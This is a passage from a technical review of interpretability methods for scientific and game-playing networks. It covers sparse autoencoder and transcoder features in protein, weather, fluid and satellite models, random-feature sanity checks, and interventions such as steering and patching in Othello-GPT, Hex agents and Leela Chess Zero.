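Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the activation, as before. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. What remains is $\mathbf{f}$, the list of feature activations. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in activation space, so the second equation rebuilds the activation as a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its score, plus a constant $\mathbf{b}$. Training reduces

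$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{z}-\hat{\mathbf{z}}\|^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large feature activations and pushes most of them to zero, much as the penalty on weights did in McGrath and colleagues' probes. With TopK, $\lambda$ can be zero because the cut-off already guarantees sparsity.

Suppose a layer has only two units, and the network uses them for three concepts, A, B and C, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. When C is present with strength 5, the activation is $(3,4)$, and someone reading the units separately would conclude that A and B are present. An autoencoder that had learned the three directions would score them 3, 4 and 5. With $k=1$ it keeps only C, and $5\times(0.6,0.8)$ rebuilds the activation exactly. A and B together would also rebuild it exactly, as $3\times(1,0)+4\times(0,1)$. The autoencoder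 selects C because C uses one feature instead of two, so it would be wrong if the network had represented A and B together.

The loss has no term for whether features are meaningful. In their review of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish good reconstruction from recovery of a network's real structure.

A transcoder has the same parts but a different target. It receives the input $\mathbf{x}$ to one component of the network and tries to predict that component's output $\mathbf{y}$:

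$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\|^2$$

An autoencoder's features describe the information at one place in the network. A transcoder's features lie between an input and an output, which makes them more useful for tracing how the network computes something.

### How protein features get their names

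A finished dictionary contains thousands of features identified only by number. To name one, a researcher looks at the inputs that activate it most and guesses what they have in common. If a database of labelled inputs exists, a program can also compare each feature with each label. The usual score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where precision, $P$, is the share of the feature's activations that fall on the label, and recall, $R$, is the share of labelled cases that the feature catches.

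In the preprint *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) did this for the smallest version of ESM-2, a protein language model with six layers of 320 numbers for each amino acid. They learned 10,240 features per layer from the model's activations on 5 million protein sequences. They then compared the features with 433 concepts, such as binding sites, structural motifs and functional regions, from the curated protein database Swiss-Prot. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched some concept with an $F_1$ above 0.5 in both a validation set and a held-out set. At most 46 of a layer's original numbers, which they call neurons, did so. The features matched 143 different concepts, and the neurons matched 15.

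Part of that gap exists because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. In the best layers, about 25 percent of features and 14 percent of neurons matched a concept. The wider range of concepts matched by features is better evidence that the autoencoder found something that isn't visible in individual neurons, although 10,240 features also have more chances to match a rare label than 320 neurons do.

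The scoring rule affects how closely a label matches what its feature detects. One feature is active at just two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but it covers only 1.1 percent of the region, so its ordinary $F_1$ would be 0.02. Simon and Zou counted a region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raises the score to 1. This avoids penalizing a very specific feature, but the label then describes much more than the feature detects. A label can also be too narrow. Three features received the label of one family of barrel-shaped proteins, with scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611, but only the first was specific to that family. The other two responded to barrels in general.

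Some of the features' apparent mistakes were gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature marks a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern shared by a group of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label, and another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the exception. A different feature exposed a missing label for a peptidase S1 domain, which other databases had also recorded. In a third case, the features suggested where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but laboratory work would have to confirm this. The network had learned concepts that biologists already have and applied them to proteins that Swiss-Prot's curators had not fully labelled.

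Across the layers, Swiss-Prot concepts accounted for fewer than 20 percent of the features. To describe more features, Simon and Zou showed the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees and asked for a description. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.72. Claude had the proteins' Swiss-Prot entries for both steps, so a feature that follows a catalogued family would be easy to describe and predict.

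Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) published a similar study in *PNAS*. They expanded a protein representation from 480 numbers to about 20,000, most of them inactive for any given protein, according to MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*. The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* reports that the team also had Claude annotate the results with details such as a protein's name, family and related pathways. The MIT article describes the study as the first use of the method on protein language models, but the InterPLM preprint was already public in 2024, and a scientist quoted by The Scientist places the paper in a group that appeared at around the same time. The fact that separate teams found features they could interpret is encouraging. But both teams based their feature names on existing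 descriptions of proteins, so agreement between them is weak evidence about anything those descriptions leave out.

### A prophage feature and a cyclone feature

A feature's name can be useful but unreliable, fitting the examples that suggested it well and others badly. Evo 2, a large model of DNA sequences trained without prophage labels, has a feature that its developers associated with prophages, the genomes of viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tests this feature on other genomes. In some, the feature was active neatly over the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Together with a clustering step, it reached an average score of 0.636 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier based on Evo 2.

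Other researchers now build on these feature names. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* compares features from new autoencoders for a smaller Evo 2 model with 15 features that earlier work had linked to biology. If some of the 15 names are only roughly right, their errors carry over into the comparison.

Features are easier to study in weather models because anyone can view them on a map. GraphCast, a forecasting model from Google DeepMind, holds 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on a mesh around the globe. MacMillan and Ouellette learned 4,096 features from the eighth of its 16 layers, with 32 active at each point, and compared them with hand-labeled maps of tropical cyclones. The best feature had an $F_1$ of 0.48, and the best single neuron 0.01. Only about one point in 10,000 lies inside a cyclone, so 0.48 is a good result, although the feature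 and the maps still disagree often. Strengthening or weakening this feature also strengthened or weakened the hurricanes in GraphCast's forecasts, which is further evidence that it represents cyclones.

MacMillan and Ouellette also found two features that follow the yearly spread and retreat of sea ice, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so they infer that it derives the extent of the ice from other variables. They acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation. Polar temperatures, which GraphCast does receive, also follow a yearly cycle. The evidence would be more convincing if the features followed the ice in years when it departed from its usual seasonal pattern.

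Other features reflected GraphCast's construction more than the weather. They were active in a regular pattern on the mesh, where some points have more long-range connections than others. This pattern is easy to recognise as an artefact on a map. A protein or genome model could have similar features, but a biologist would have no such map to help her recognise them.

### Difficulties with a simple fluid

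Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) had much less success with a physics model, even though they chose a system whose equations are known. Their case study, *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, examines Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter network trained on simulations of nineteen kinds of physical system. They looked at shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices. They learned 22,528 features from the middle of the network.

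Nobody can inspect that many by eye, so they ranked the features by how closely each one's total activation followed enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is swirling:

$$\mathcal{E}=\int|\omega|^2\,dx$$

where $\omega$ is the local rate of rotation. In their reference simulation, the best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the enstrophy values in time and found that 99 percent of the resulting correlations were below 0.30. But between 6 and 10 percent of all the features exceeded that threshold (the paper gives both figures), which means well over a thousand candidates for one physical quantity. The threshold is also rather lenient. Shuffling destroys the smoothness of the enstrophy curve, and two smooth curves that drift over time often correlate strongly by accident.

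The maps of the top features were no clearer. Early in two simulations with different viscosity, the same features marked the same kinds of region, such as the channels between layers. At later time steps, a feature that had marked one kind of structure could mark another, or nothing recognisable. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald can't tell whether Walrus represents the flow in an unfamiliar way or whether the autoencoder, applied to only one of the model's layers, fails to capture the representation. They also warn that with more than 20,000 features, researchers can easily find a pattern they hoped to see.

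### Chess features with a location

Chess features are easier to name when each activation belongs to a particular square. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed *Chessformer*, a transformer that achieves this by processing the 64 squares as separate items. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 8,192 features on Maia-3, a version of Chessformer that predicts human moves. Each feature in this kind of transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several layers. Many of the features correspond to forks, pins and other tactics, and are most active on the squares involved. Others could not be understood from whole positions alone, but became clear when the researchers saw which squares they were active on.

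Monroe and colleagues annotated the first 20 features from each layer. Because the numbering is arbitrary, this is close to a random sample and more representative than a set of hand-picked examples. They call the analysis preliminary, and the evidence consists of annotated examples. Maia-3 could be expected to have features for forks and pins, since it learned from games between people who look for both. Applying the same method to a superhuman engine would be a better way to search for novel concepts, but a person would still have to recognise what the active squares have in common, which would be hardest for unfamiliar features.

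### Testing a name as a hypothesis

When researchers name a feature, they make a claim about how it responds to inputs they haven't examined. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label based on selected examples weak evidence. They ask for predictions on new cases, including difficult ones that resemble inputs that activate the feature but should not activate it.

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) built such a test for Boltz-1, an open-source program that predicts protein structures. They separate three questions that researchers often treat as one: whether a feature's examples have something in common, whether anyone can describe it, and whether the description predicts anything.

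To test whether a feature responded to a common pattern, the researchers showed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, five short stretches of protein. The feature was active in four of them, and Claude had to pick the one where it was inactive, which it could do without naming the feature. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Of 141 rarely active features, 17 passed, meaning Claude was right at least half the time. But a simple rule that compared only which amino acids the feature had marked did slightly better overall, with 36.3 percent correct against Claude's 34.3, and 16 of the 17 features also passed with the rule. Claude was mostly checking whether a feature always picked the same amino acid. The researchers' instructions had told it to start with that check, which at least partly explains the bias.

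A feature's preference for one amino acid is real, but it reveals very little about what the network has learned, because the amino acid's identity is already in the input. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and repeated their analysis, hundreds of features for particular amino acids remained, but every match with a Swiss-Prot concept disappeared.

Jedryszek and Crook then had Claude write a description of each feature and checked the 17 that had passed. They split each description into a claim about the amino acid and a claim about its surroundings. For instance, "Active on zinc-binding histidines" implies that the feature prefers histidines to other amino acids and zinc-binding histidines to other histidines. All 17 claims about the amino acid held, as did 11 of the 16 testable claims about surroundings. One of the successful descriptions was of a feature for a histidine in a three-letter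 motif found in kinases, a large family of enzymes. The feature was active on only 9 of the motif's 23 occurrences in the data, but it was active 114 times as often there as on histidines in general. The five descriptions that failed were as plausible as the others, although some of the tests had too little data to be conclusive.

The judge also needs testing. Jedryszek and Crook first limited Claude's answers to 16 tokens, and it got 17 percent right on a set of easy features with known answers. With 512 tokens, it got 97 percent right. Without those known cases, they might have concluded that the features were incoherent.

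### What random networks and random features can match

The most serious objection to these studies, raised by two critiques of work on language models, is that meaningless features can also score well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) gave the features random, untrained directions. According to a summary in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026), these features nearly matched trained ones on common measures of interpretability. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary autoencoders on networks with random weights. The same summary reports that the resulting features scored about as well as features from trained networks.

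Benson and colleagues themselves tested random directions on AlphaEarth, a scientific model that turns a year of satellite images into 64 numbers for each ten-metre pixel. The researchers learned 1,024 features from these numbers, with an average of 16 active at a time, and compared them with 20 groups of concepts taken from published maps, such as water and cropland. The original 64 numbers were related to a median of 12 groups each. Features with learned and random directions did about equally well, with 88 percent of the learned features and 89 percent of the random ones related to at most one group, so the apparent gain in clarity on this measure did not depend on learning the directions.

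Most sparse features look specific because they are rarely active. A typical feature is active on 1.6 percent of pixels, but a feature that is usually inactive counts as related to a group only if it is active on about 30 percent of that group's pixels. Most sparse features can't reach that threshold for any group, and 80 percent of the learned features matched none.

The random directions did, however, leave 22 percent of the variation in AlphaEarth's numbers unexplained, compared with 2.7 percent for learned directions. So training does find structure in the activations, but the usual interpretability scores don't measure it. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion from the work on random networks. They take similar average scores to show that a metric cannot be used to distinguish learned computation from structure that was there before training, not that all features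 are meaningless.

The protein and weather studies answer Heap and colleagues' objection fairly well for their two networks. In Simon and Zou's shuffled network, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. MacMillan and Ouellette trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features had daily and seasonal rhythms too, because the weather data do, but they mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, whereas the trained model's features appeared to follow the weather. Neither study answers Korznikov and colleagues' objection, which would require testing random feature directions on the trained network, as the satellite study did.

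### Different runs, different dictionaries

If a feature is a real part of a network, a second autoencoder with a different random start should find it again, but often it does not. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast and followed 205 cyclones over two years. The $F_1$ of the best feature for a cyclone's position ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five runs. The best feature scored far higher than the second best in one run, but only slightly higher in another. Whether someone who had trained only one autoencoder would have reported a single "cyclone feature" therefore depends on which run they had.

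Liu and colleagues argue that the overall arrangement recurs even though the individual features change. They measure how widely the network spreads information about a property with

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total match with that property. If one feature has everything, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1, and if ten share equally, it is 10. In their main dictionary it was 18.5 for a cyclone's position, 59.5 for the pattern of air pressure around it and 703 for its intensity. Position and pressure also shared a small set of features. The evidence that this arrangement recurs is thinner than the claim. For the comparison between runs they used only the four features that best matched position, so the number had to lie between 1 and 4, and for pressure it ranged from 1.16 to 2.88.

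In GraphCast's early layers, the best position feature matched the cyclone's current position, but in deep layers it more closely matched the cyclone's position six hours later. This makes sense for a network that turns the present weather into a forecast. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with five autoencoders at every layer.

Keeping only the features that recur across runs can discard ones that track something real. Jedryszek and Crook compared three dictionaries for Boltz-1. Among the features that best matched each known concept, 56 percent of those for amino acids recurred in all three, but only 15 percent of those for biological function did. Keeping only the stable features would have made the search for interpretable ones about four times as efficient, but it would also have discarded four of the five features for functional sites, including those for the kinase histidine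 and zinc binding. Independent annotations supported the discarded features. The rare, specific features that a discovery might depend on seem to be the hardest to reproduce.

### Was the comparison with single neurons fair?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders mainly because they think single neurons mix unrelated concepts, and in the protein and weather studies neurons did much worse than features. But the comparisons were not entirely fair. Simon and Zou rescaled each neuron's values to run from 0 to 1 and tested only whether high values matched a concept, so a neuron that signals a concept with a strongly negative value would have failed.

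MacMillan and Ouellette's test did allow for negative values, and their best neuron still scored only 0.01. Both studies use "neuron" to mean an entry in the list of numbers that a layer passes on. Language-model researchers often use the word for units inside a layer, which may be easier to interpret. Repeating the protein comparison with those units, and counting both positive and negative values, would show how much of the gap remains.

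### Finding unknown concepts and using known ones

Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders are useful for finding concepts nobody has specified, but less suited to acting on concepts people already have. There is good evidence for the second claim. Someone with labelled examples of a concept can fit a probe directly, which usually works at least as well as using an autoencoder feature. The Evo 2 classifier found prophages better than the prophage feature did. In the satellite study, the best of AlphaEarth's original numbers separated its concept from everything else with an average score of 0.84, compared with 0.75 for the best feature and 0.5 for guessing. In one language-model benchmark described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, using the difference between average activations to switch the output language scored 84.5, while a method based on autoencoder features scored 42.3,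 though the two used different layers.

A feature's name is also a poor guide to what to change in a network. The name comes from the inputs that activate the feature, and a feature that accompanies a behaviour may do little to cause it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) asked the language model Gemma-2-9B to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the feature most strongly associated with the answer hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

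The first half of the position, that autoencoders are good for discovery, is harder to assess because most features match no existing label, as one would expect whether they are discoveries or noise. Catalogues of known biology are short, so a feature could easily detect a real motif that nobody has listed. One of the main databases of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. But the features with random directions in the satellite study mostly matched nothing either, so a large number of unmatched features is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

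Plausible-looking discoveries need the same suspicion. Benson and colleagues identified three features that seemed to divide woody vegetation into tropical, dry and northern types. Of the areas that most activated the tropical feature, 80 percent had a rainforest climate. But when they divided forest areas into compact regions at random, those regions matched the climate and vegetation maps about as well as the features did, because climate varies smoothly from place to place. The features may mark types of vegetation or only geographic regions, and finding out which would require data from the ground.

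Biologists can at least use experiments to test features that match no known concept. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) treat features that help predict a protein's properties but have no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features associated with stability at high temperatures in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some of these features mark known stabilising elements, and others mark amino acids that nobody had connected with stability. A laboratory could replace those amino acids and measure the effect on stability.

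*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with existing laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. The more positions at which a mutation silenced a named feature, the more function the protein lost, although the autoencoder had not been trained on those measurements. The same comparison would work for a feature without a name. If the mutations that silence it also tend to damage the protein, it probably tracks something that matters to the protein.

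## Changing the network to test whether it uses a concept

A probe can show that a layer contains information about a concept, but later layers may not use that information. For example, Maia-2 can lose a piece even though a probe can read the threat from its activations. To find out whether the output depends on a concept, researchers have to change something inside the network and see how the output changes.

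### Three ways to intervene

The simplest intervention, known as steering, adds a concept vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the activation:

$$\mathbf{z}'=\mathbf{z}+\alpha\mathbf{v}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the concept. The rest of the network then runs as usual on $\mathbf{z}'$.

Two chess networks, A and B, could have identical activations $(z_1, z_2)$ at a two-unit layer. In both, the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ represents an exposed king, so a probe for it computes $0.6z_1+0.8z_2$. The later layers of A score a defensive move as $z_1+z_2$, while those of B score it as $4z_1-3z_2$. In one position, the activation is $(2,1)$, and a researcher adds the concept vector with $\alpha=5$.

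| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 1) | (5, 5) |
| Probe's reading of king exposure | 2 | 7 |
| Network A's score for the move | 3 | 10 |
| Network B's score for the move | 5 | 5 |

The probe works equally well on both networks, but only A uses king exposure to score the move. In the table, the probe's reading rises by 5 in both networks because the researcher pushed the activation in the direction that the probe measures, so an experiment has to measure the output as well.

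A second intervention, ablation, removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero. If the researcher sets the second unit to zero instead, A's score falls from 3 to 2 and B's rises from 5 to 8. Both networks depend on that unit, although B does not use king exposure. Ablation can therefore show that a component matters without showing which of the things it represents is responsible.

In the third method, activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the presence of one pawn, and copies part of the activation from one run into the other. If the output changes substantially, the copied part contained information about the difference that the network uses. The copied numbers come from a real input, so they are more natural than zeros, but the mixture of two positions may still be one the network never produces on its own.

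### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of enemy discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model had to predict a legal next move but was given only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01 percent of cases, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

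The researchers then trained a probe to read the contents of each square from the activations. At the best layer, a probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7 percent of squares. They used this probe to edit the network's internal board, changing the colour of one disc by adjusting the activation in small steps until the probe's output changed to the new colour. They had to repeat the edit at each subsequent layer, because those layers also used unedited information about earlier moves and partly restored the original disc.

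If Othello-GPT uses its internal board, editing that board should change its predictions to the moves that are legal after the edit. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 boards that can occur in a legal game and 1,000 that cannot. If an edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they compared those with the network's eight most probable moves and counted both wrong and missing ones. The network averaged 0.12 errors on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Without the edit, the averages would have been 2.68 and 2.59.

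The tests on unreachable boards are the more convincing half of the experiment, because no training game contained those boards and the network had to apply something like the rules of Othello to them. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a "world model" as a representation that ideally preserves the structure of what it represents, and counts Othello networks as evidence that language models can learn one.

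A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network labels discs as "mine" and "yours", and that using these labels makes editing much simpler. To flip a disc, they added the "mine" or "yours" direction for that square at every layer, with no step-by-step adjustment. This left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors. The new labels are easier to read, and these edits show that they also describe something the network uses.

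Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's representation of the board doesn't fully explain how it predicts legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it had all the squares right, so it can't have derived those moves from the finished board. This became more common towards the end of the game. They suspect a shortcut, since few squares are empty by then and most of those are legal moves. Editing the board representation still worked in these endgames, with 0.112 errors on average. An intervention can therefore show that the output depends on a representation even when the network also has another way to reach the answer.

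### Comparing representation with play in Hex

Another way to test for use is to set up positions where a player needs the concept to win. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* for the Hex agent whose layers they had probed. One of their nine concepts was the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces through the other. For each concept that helps the player, as the bridge does, the team built 100 boards on which the agent would lose unless it made the connecting moves. By the end of training, the agent could use all of these concepts to win.

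The agent did worse on dead cells, which cannot affect the result whichever player fills them. It still wasted moves on these cells in 25 percent of the tests, and the concept was also harder to detect with probes. This makes sense for a program trained only to win, since wasting a move in a won position does not change the result. Human players find the concept useful, so a very strong network can lack a concept that is worth teaching.

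Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish a causal link between the agent's activations and its play. They did not check whether the agent misplays a bridge on the same boards where its activations fail to represent one. All the helpful concepts also appeared in positions where the opponent was about to complete a winning chain, so a general tendency to block might explain some of the agent's success. Editing the bridge representation, as Li and colleagues edited discs, would distinguish use of the bridge concept from general blocking.

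### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

McGrath and colleagues inferred from probes that AlphaZero's network considers at least the next move without tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea by intervening on Leela's policy network, also run without search. This version of Leela is a 15-layer transformer. At each layer, it holds a separate list of 768 numbers for every square of the board, so a researcher can change the numbers for one square without changing those for the other 63 at that layer.

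The team wanted positions that are hard to solve without calculating. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with a single winning line, and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve or that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. They counted each side's moves separately, so the opponent's reply is the second move and the player's follow-up is the third. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

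For activation patching they needed a second version of each board. A program tried small random changes, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. The aim was to find details that matter only to a player who calculates. The team then copied the activation at one square and one layer from the altered board into the run on the original, and measured how far this lowered the log odds of the correct move:

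$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the move's probability.

At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. As expected, the square whose contents the program had altered and the square where the first move lands also had large effects at some layers. The most influential of the remaining 61 squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50 percent to about 37 percent. This comparison is demanding because the team picked that square separately for each puzzle.

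The next experiments tested how this information reaches the first move. In a transformer, components called attention heads pass information between squares, using a weight for each pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often has a large weight linking the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

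Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could travel between. When the third move was a rook move, the team blocked information from leaving its landing square through the rook heads, which kept the network from computing what the rook would do there, and they did the same for the other pieces. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles, while blocking heads that didn't match the moving piece had little effect. A probe could also identify the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained network.

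Together these results are good evidence that Leela uses information about a future move to choose the present one. But they come from selected puzzles, and the selection favoured sacrifices. In 83 percent of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original collection, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures the piece just offered. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per position and do not know Leela's exact algorithm. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extends the evidence to board states up to seven moves ahead and to several alternative lines, but finds that the behaviour depends heavily on the position.

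### When later layers override the calculation

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so they could not see cases in which it looks ahead correctly and then plays something else. Sandmann and colleagues searched for such cases. To find the move the network would play after a given layer, such as layer 9, they left out the contributions of all later layers and applied the policy's output stage directly. With otherwise similar selection rules, they found 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at some earlier layer but not in the final output, and 23,601 that Leela solved.

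They then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the 8,648 failures and found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. Setting the same single attention weight to zero still lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. So Leela had represented the winning line, and this representation still raised the odds of the right move. Most of these puzzles (87.3 percent) involve a sacrifice, but Leela chose a quiet move in 68.3 percent of them.

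To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, the team used Stockfish's hand-written terms as rough measures of safe and aggressive play. For each term, they calculated the change in activations that would make the policy favour moves that raise it. For the safe terms, they then steered in the opposite direction. The recovery rate of 71.7 percent comes from steering on one term, the opponent's threats, at layer 13. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same intervention raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random changes of the same size helped far less.

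Steering also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles in the broader set that no layer had solved before, so it did more than uncover suppressed answers. Puzzles usually have bold solutions, so any push towards bolder play should find some of them, whether or not the network had already calculated the answer. The experiment shows that Leela's caution contributes to these failures, but it can't show that caution was the main cause in any particular position.

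These results make it harder to say why Leela chose a move. If a student asks why it played a quiet move in one of these puzzles, describing its look-ahead would explain a real computation that favored a different move. An explanation based on its caution might be accurate, but it would teach the student a mistake. Leela's value output also rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move Leela played in 97.0 percent of these cases, and the tree search used in training would have given the winning move 93.1 percent of its visits on average. Because the policy, the value and the search can support different moves, an explanation has to specify which of them it explains. The disagreements may be the most useful part for a student, since they identify positions where normal caution is wrong.

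### Tracing a whole decision

While Jenner and colleagues knew which computation they were looking for, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace everything that leads to a move in a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They used transcoders for the parts of each layer that process squares separately, and a similar sparse method for the attention heads. This gave them thousands of features, each of which can be active on particular squares.

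To build a pathway for a move, they remove the active features one by one:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,a\,\mathbf{w},\qquad \alpha=-1$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the layer's activation, $a$ is how active the feature is and $\mathbf{w}$ is its direction, so $\alpha=-1$ subtracts exactly what the feature contributed. The researchers record how much the move's probability changes and keep the features with the largest effects. They then subtract each of these features again and measure how much later features weaken or strengthen. They draw each effect as an arrow from one feature to another, then remove the weakest features and arrows to make the diagram small enough to read.

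A diagram's usefulness depends on its labels. Lin and colleagues named some features and wrote a rule for each name that a computer could check. They then calculated each label's precision and recall, as Simon and Zou did for protein features.

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| Enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
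| Skewer that wins the player's queen or rook | 71.5% | 11.6% |

In this kind of skewer, a check forces the king to move and exposes the queen or rook behind it. Most of the feature's activations occur in positions with such a skewer, but the feature is inactive in about 88 percent of skewers. Lin and colleagues suggest that the label is too coarse, and that the network divides what players call skewers among several narrower features. In that case, an accurate label would have to specify which skewers this feature covers. The feature may also track something that often accompanies a skewer, since more than a quarter of its activations occur without one. Either way, someone who knew only the label could not predict when the feature would be active. The perfect scores for pawns are less impressive than they look because the input already contains every pawn's location.

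Three chess players also rated how consistent the activations of features and neurons were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and single neurons 2.05. The ratings support using features rather than neurons, but they don't test the labels.

The team's main example is a position in which White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. Leela's policy assigns this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture with check and 26.1 percent for another queen capture. One feature in the pathway marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. It is active on g7, where a black knight stands, but not on h7 beyond it. When the researchers copied the feature's activation from g7 to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 percent. A chess player would expect this, because the move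 would no longer be mate if the rook could recapture.

Their explanation of why Leela hesitates is less secure. Removing the feature for White's own pawn on g2 raised Leela's preference for the mating move to 90.6 percent. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and they argue that Leela gives such defensive connections too much weight, so the queen seems safe and attacking with it seems less urgent. But the feature does little more than detect the pawn, and taking the pawn off the board itself has almost the same effect (91.7 percent), so the intervention confirms that the pawn matters but doesn't show why.

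Other measurements fit the explanation poorly. When Lin and colleagues directly suppressed a later feature they connect with the queen's protection, the mating move's probability rose by only 3.62 percent. Removing the pawn feature also reduced the probability of the other queen capture from 26.1 percent to 0.3 percent, which a general tendency to move the queen would not predict. Overweighted defence is a reasonable hypothesis about this position, but the pathway evidence does not yet establish it.

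### How interventions can mislead

In the same position, the mate works because White's bishop on d3 also covers h7. Lin and colleagues found three attention features that pass this information along, but blocking the link from d3 to h7 in all three lowered the mating move's probability only from 28.75 to 23.35 percent. They attribute the small effect to backup, meaning that similar features in other layers still supply the information. Backup makes negative results hard to interpret, because a network may depend on a concept and still perform well after a researcher removes one representation of it.

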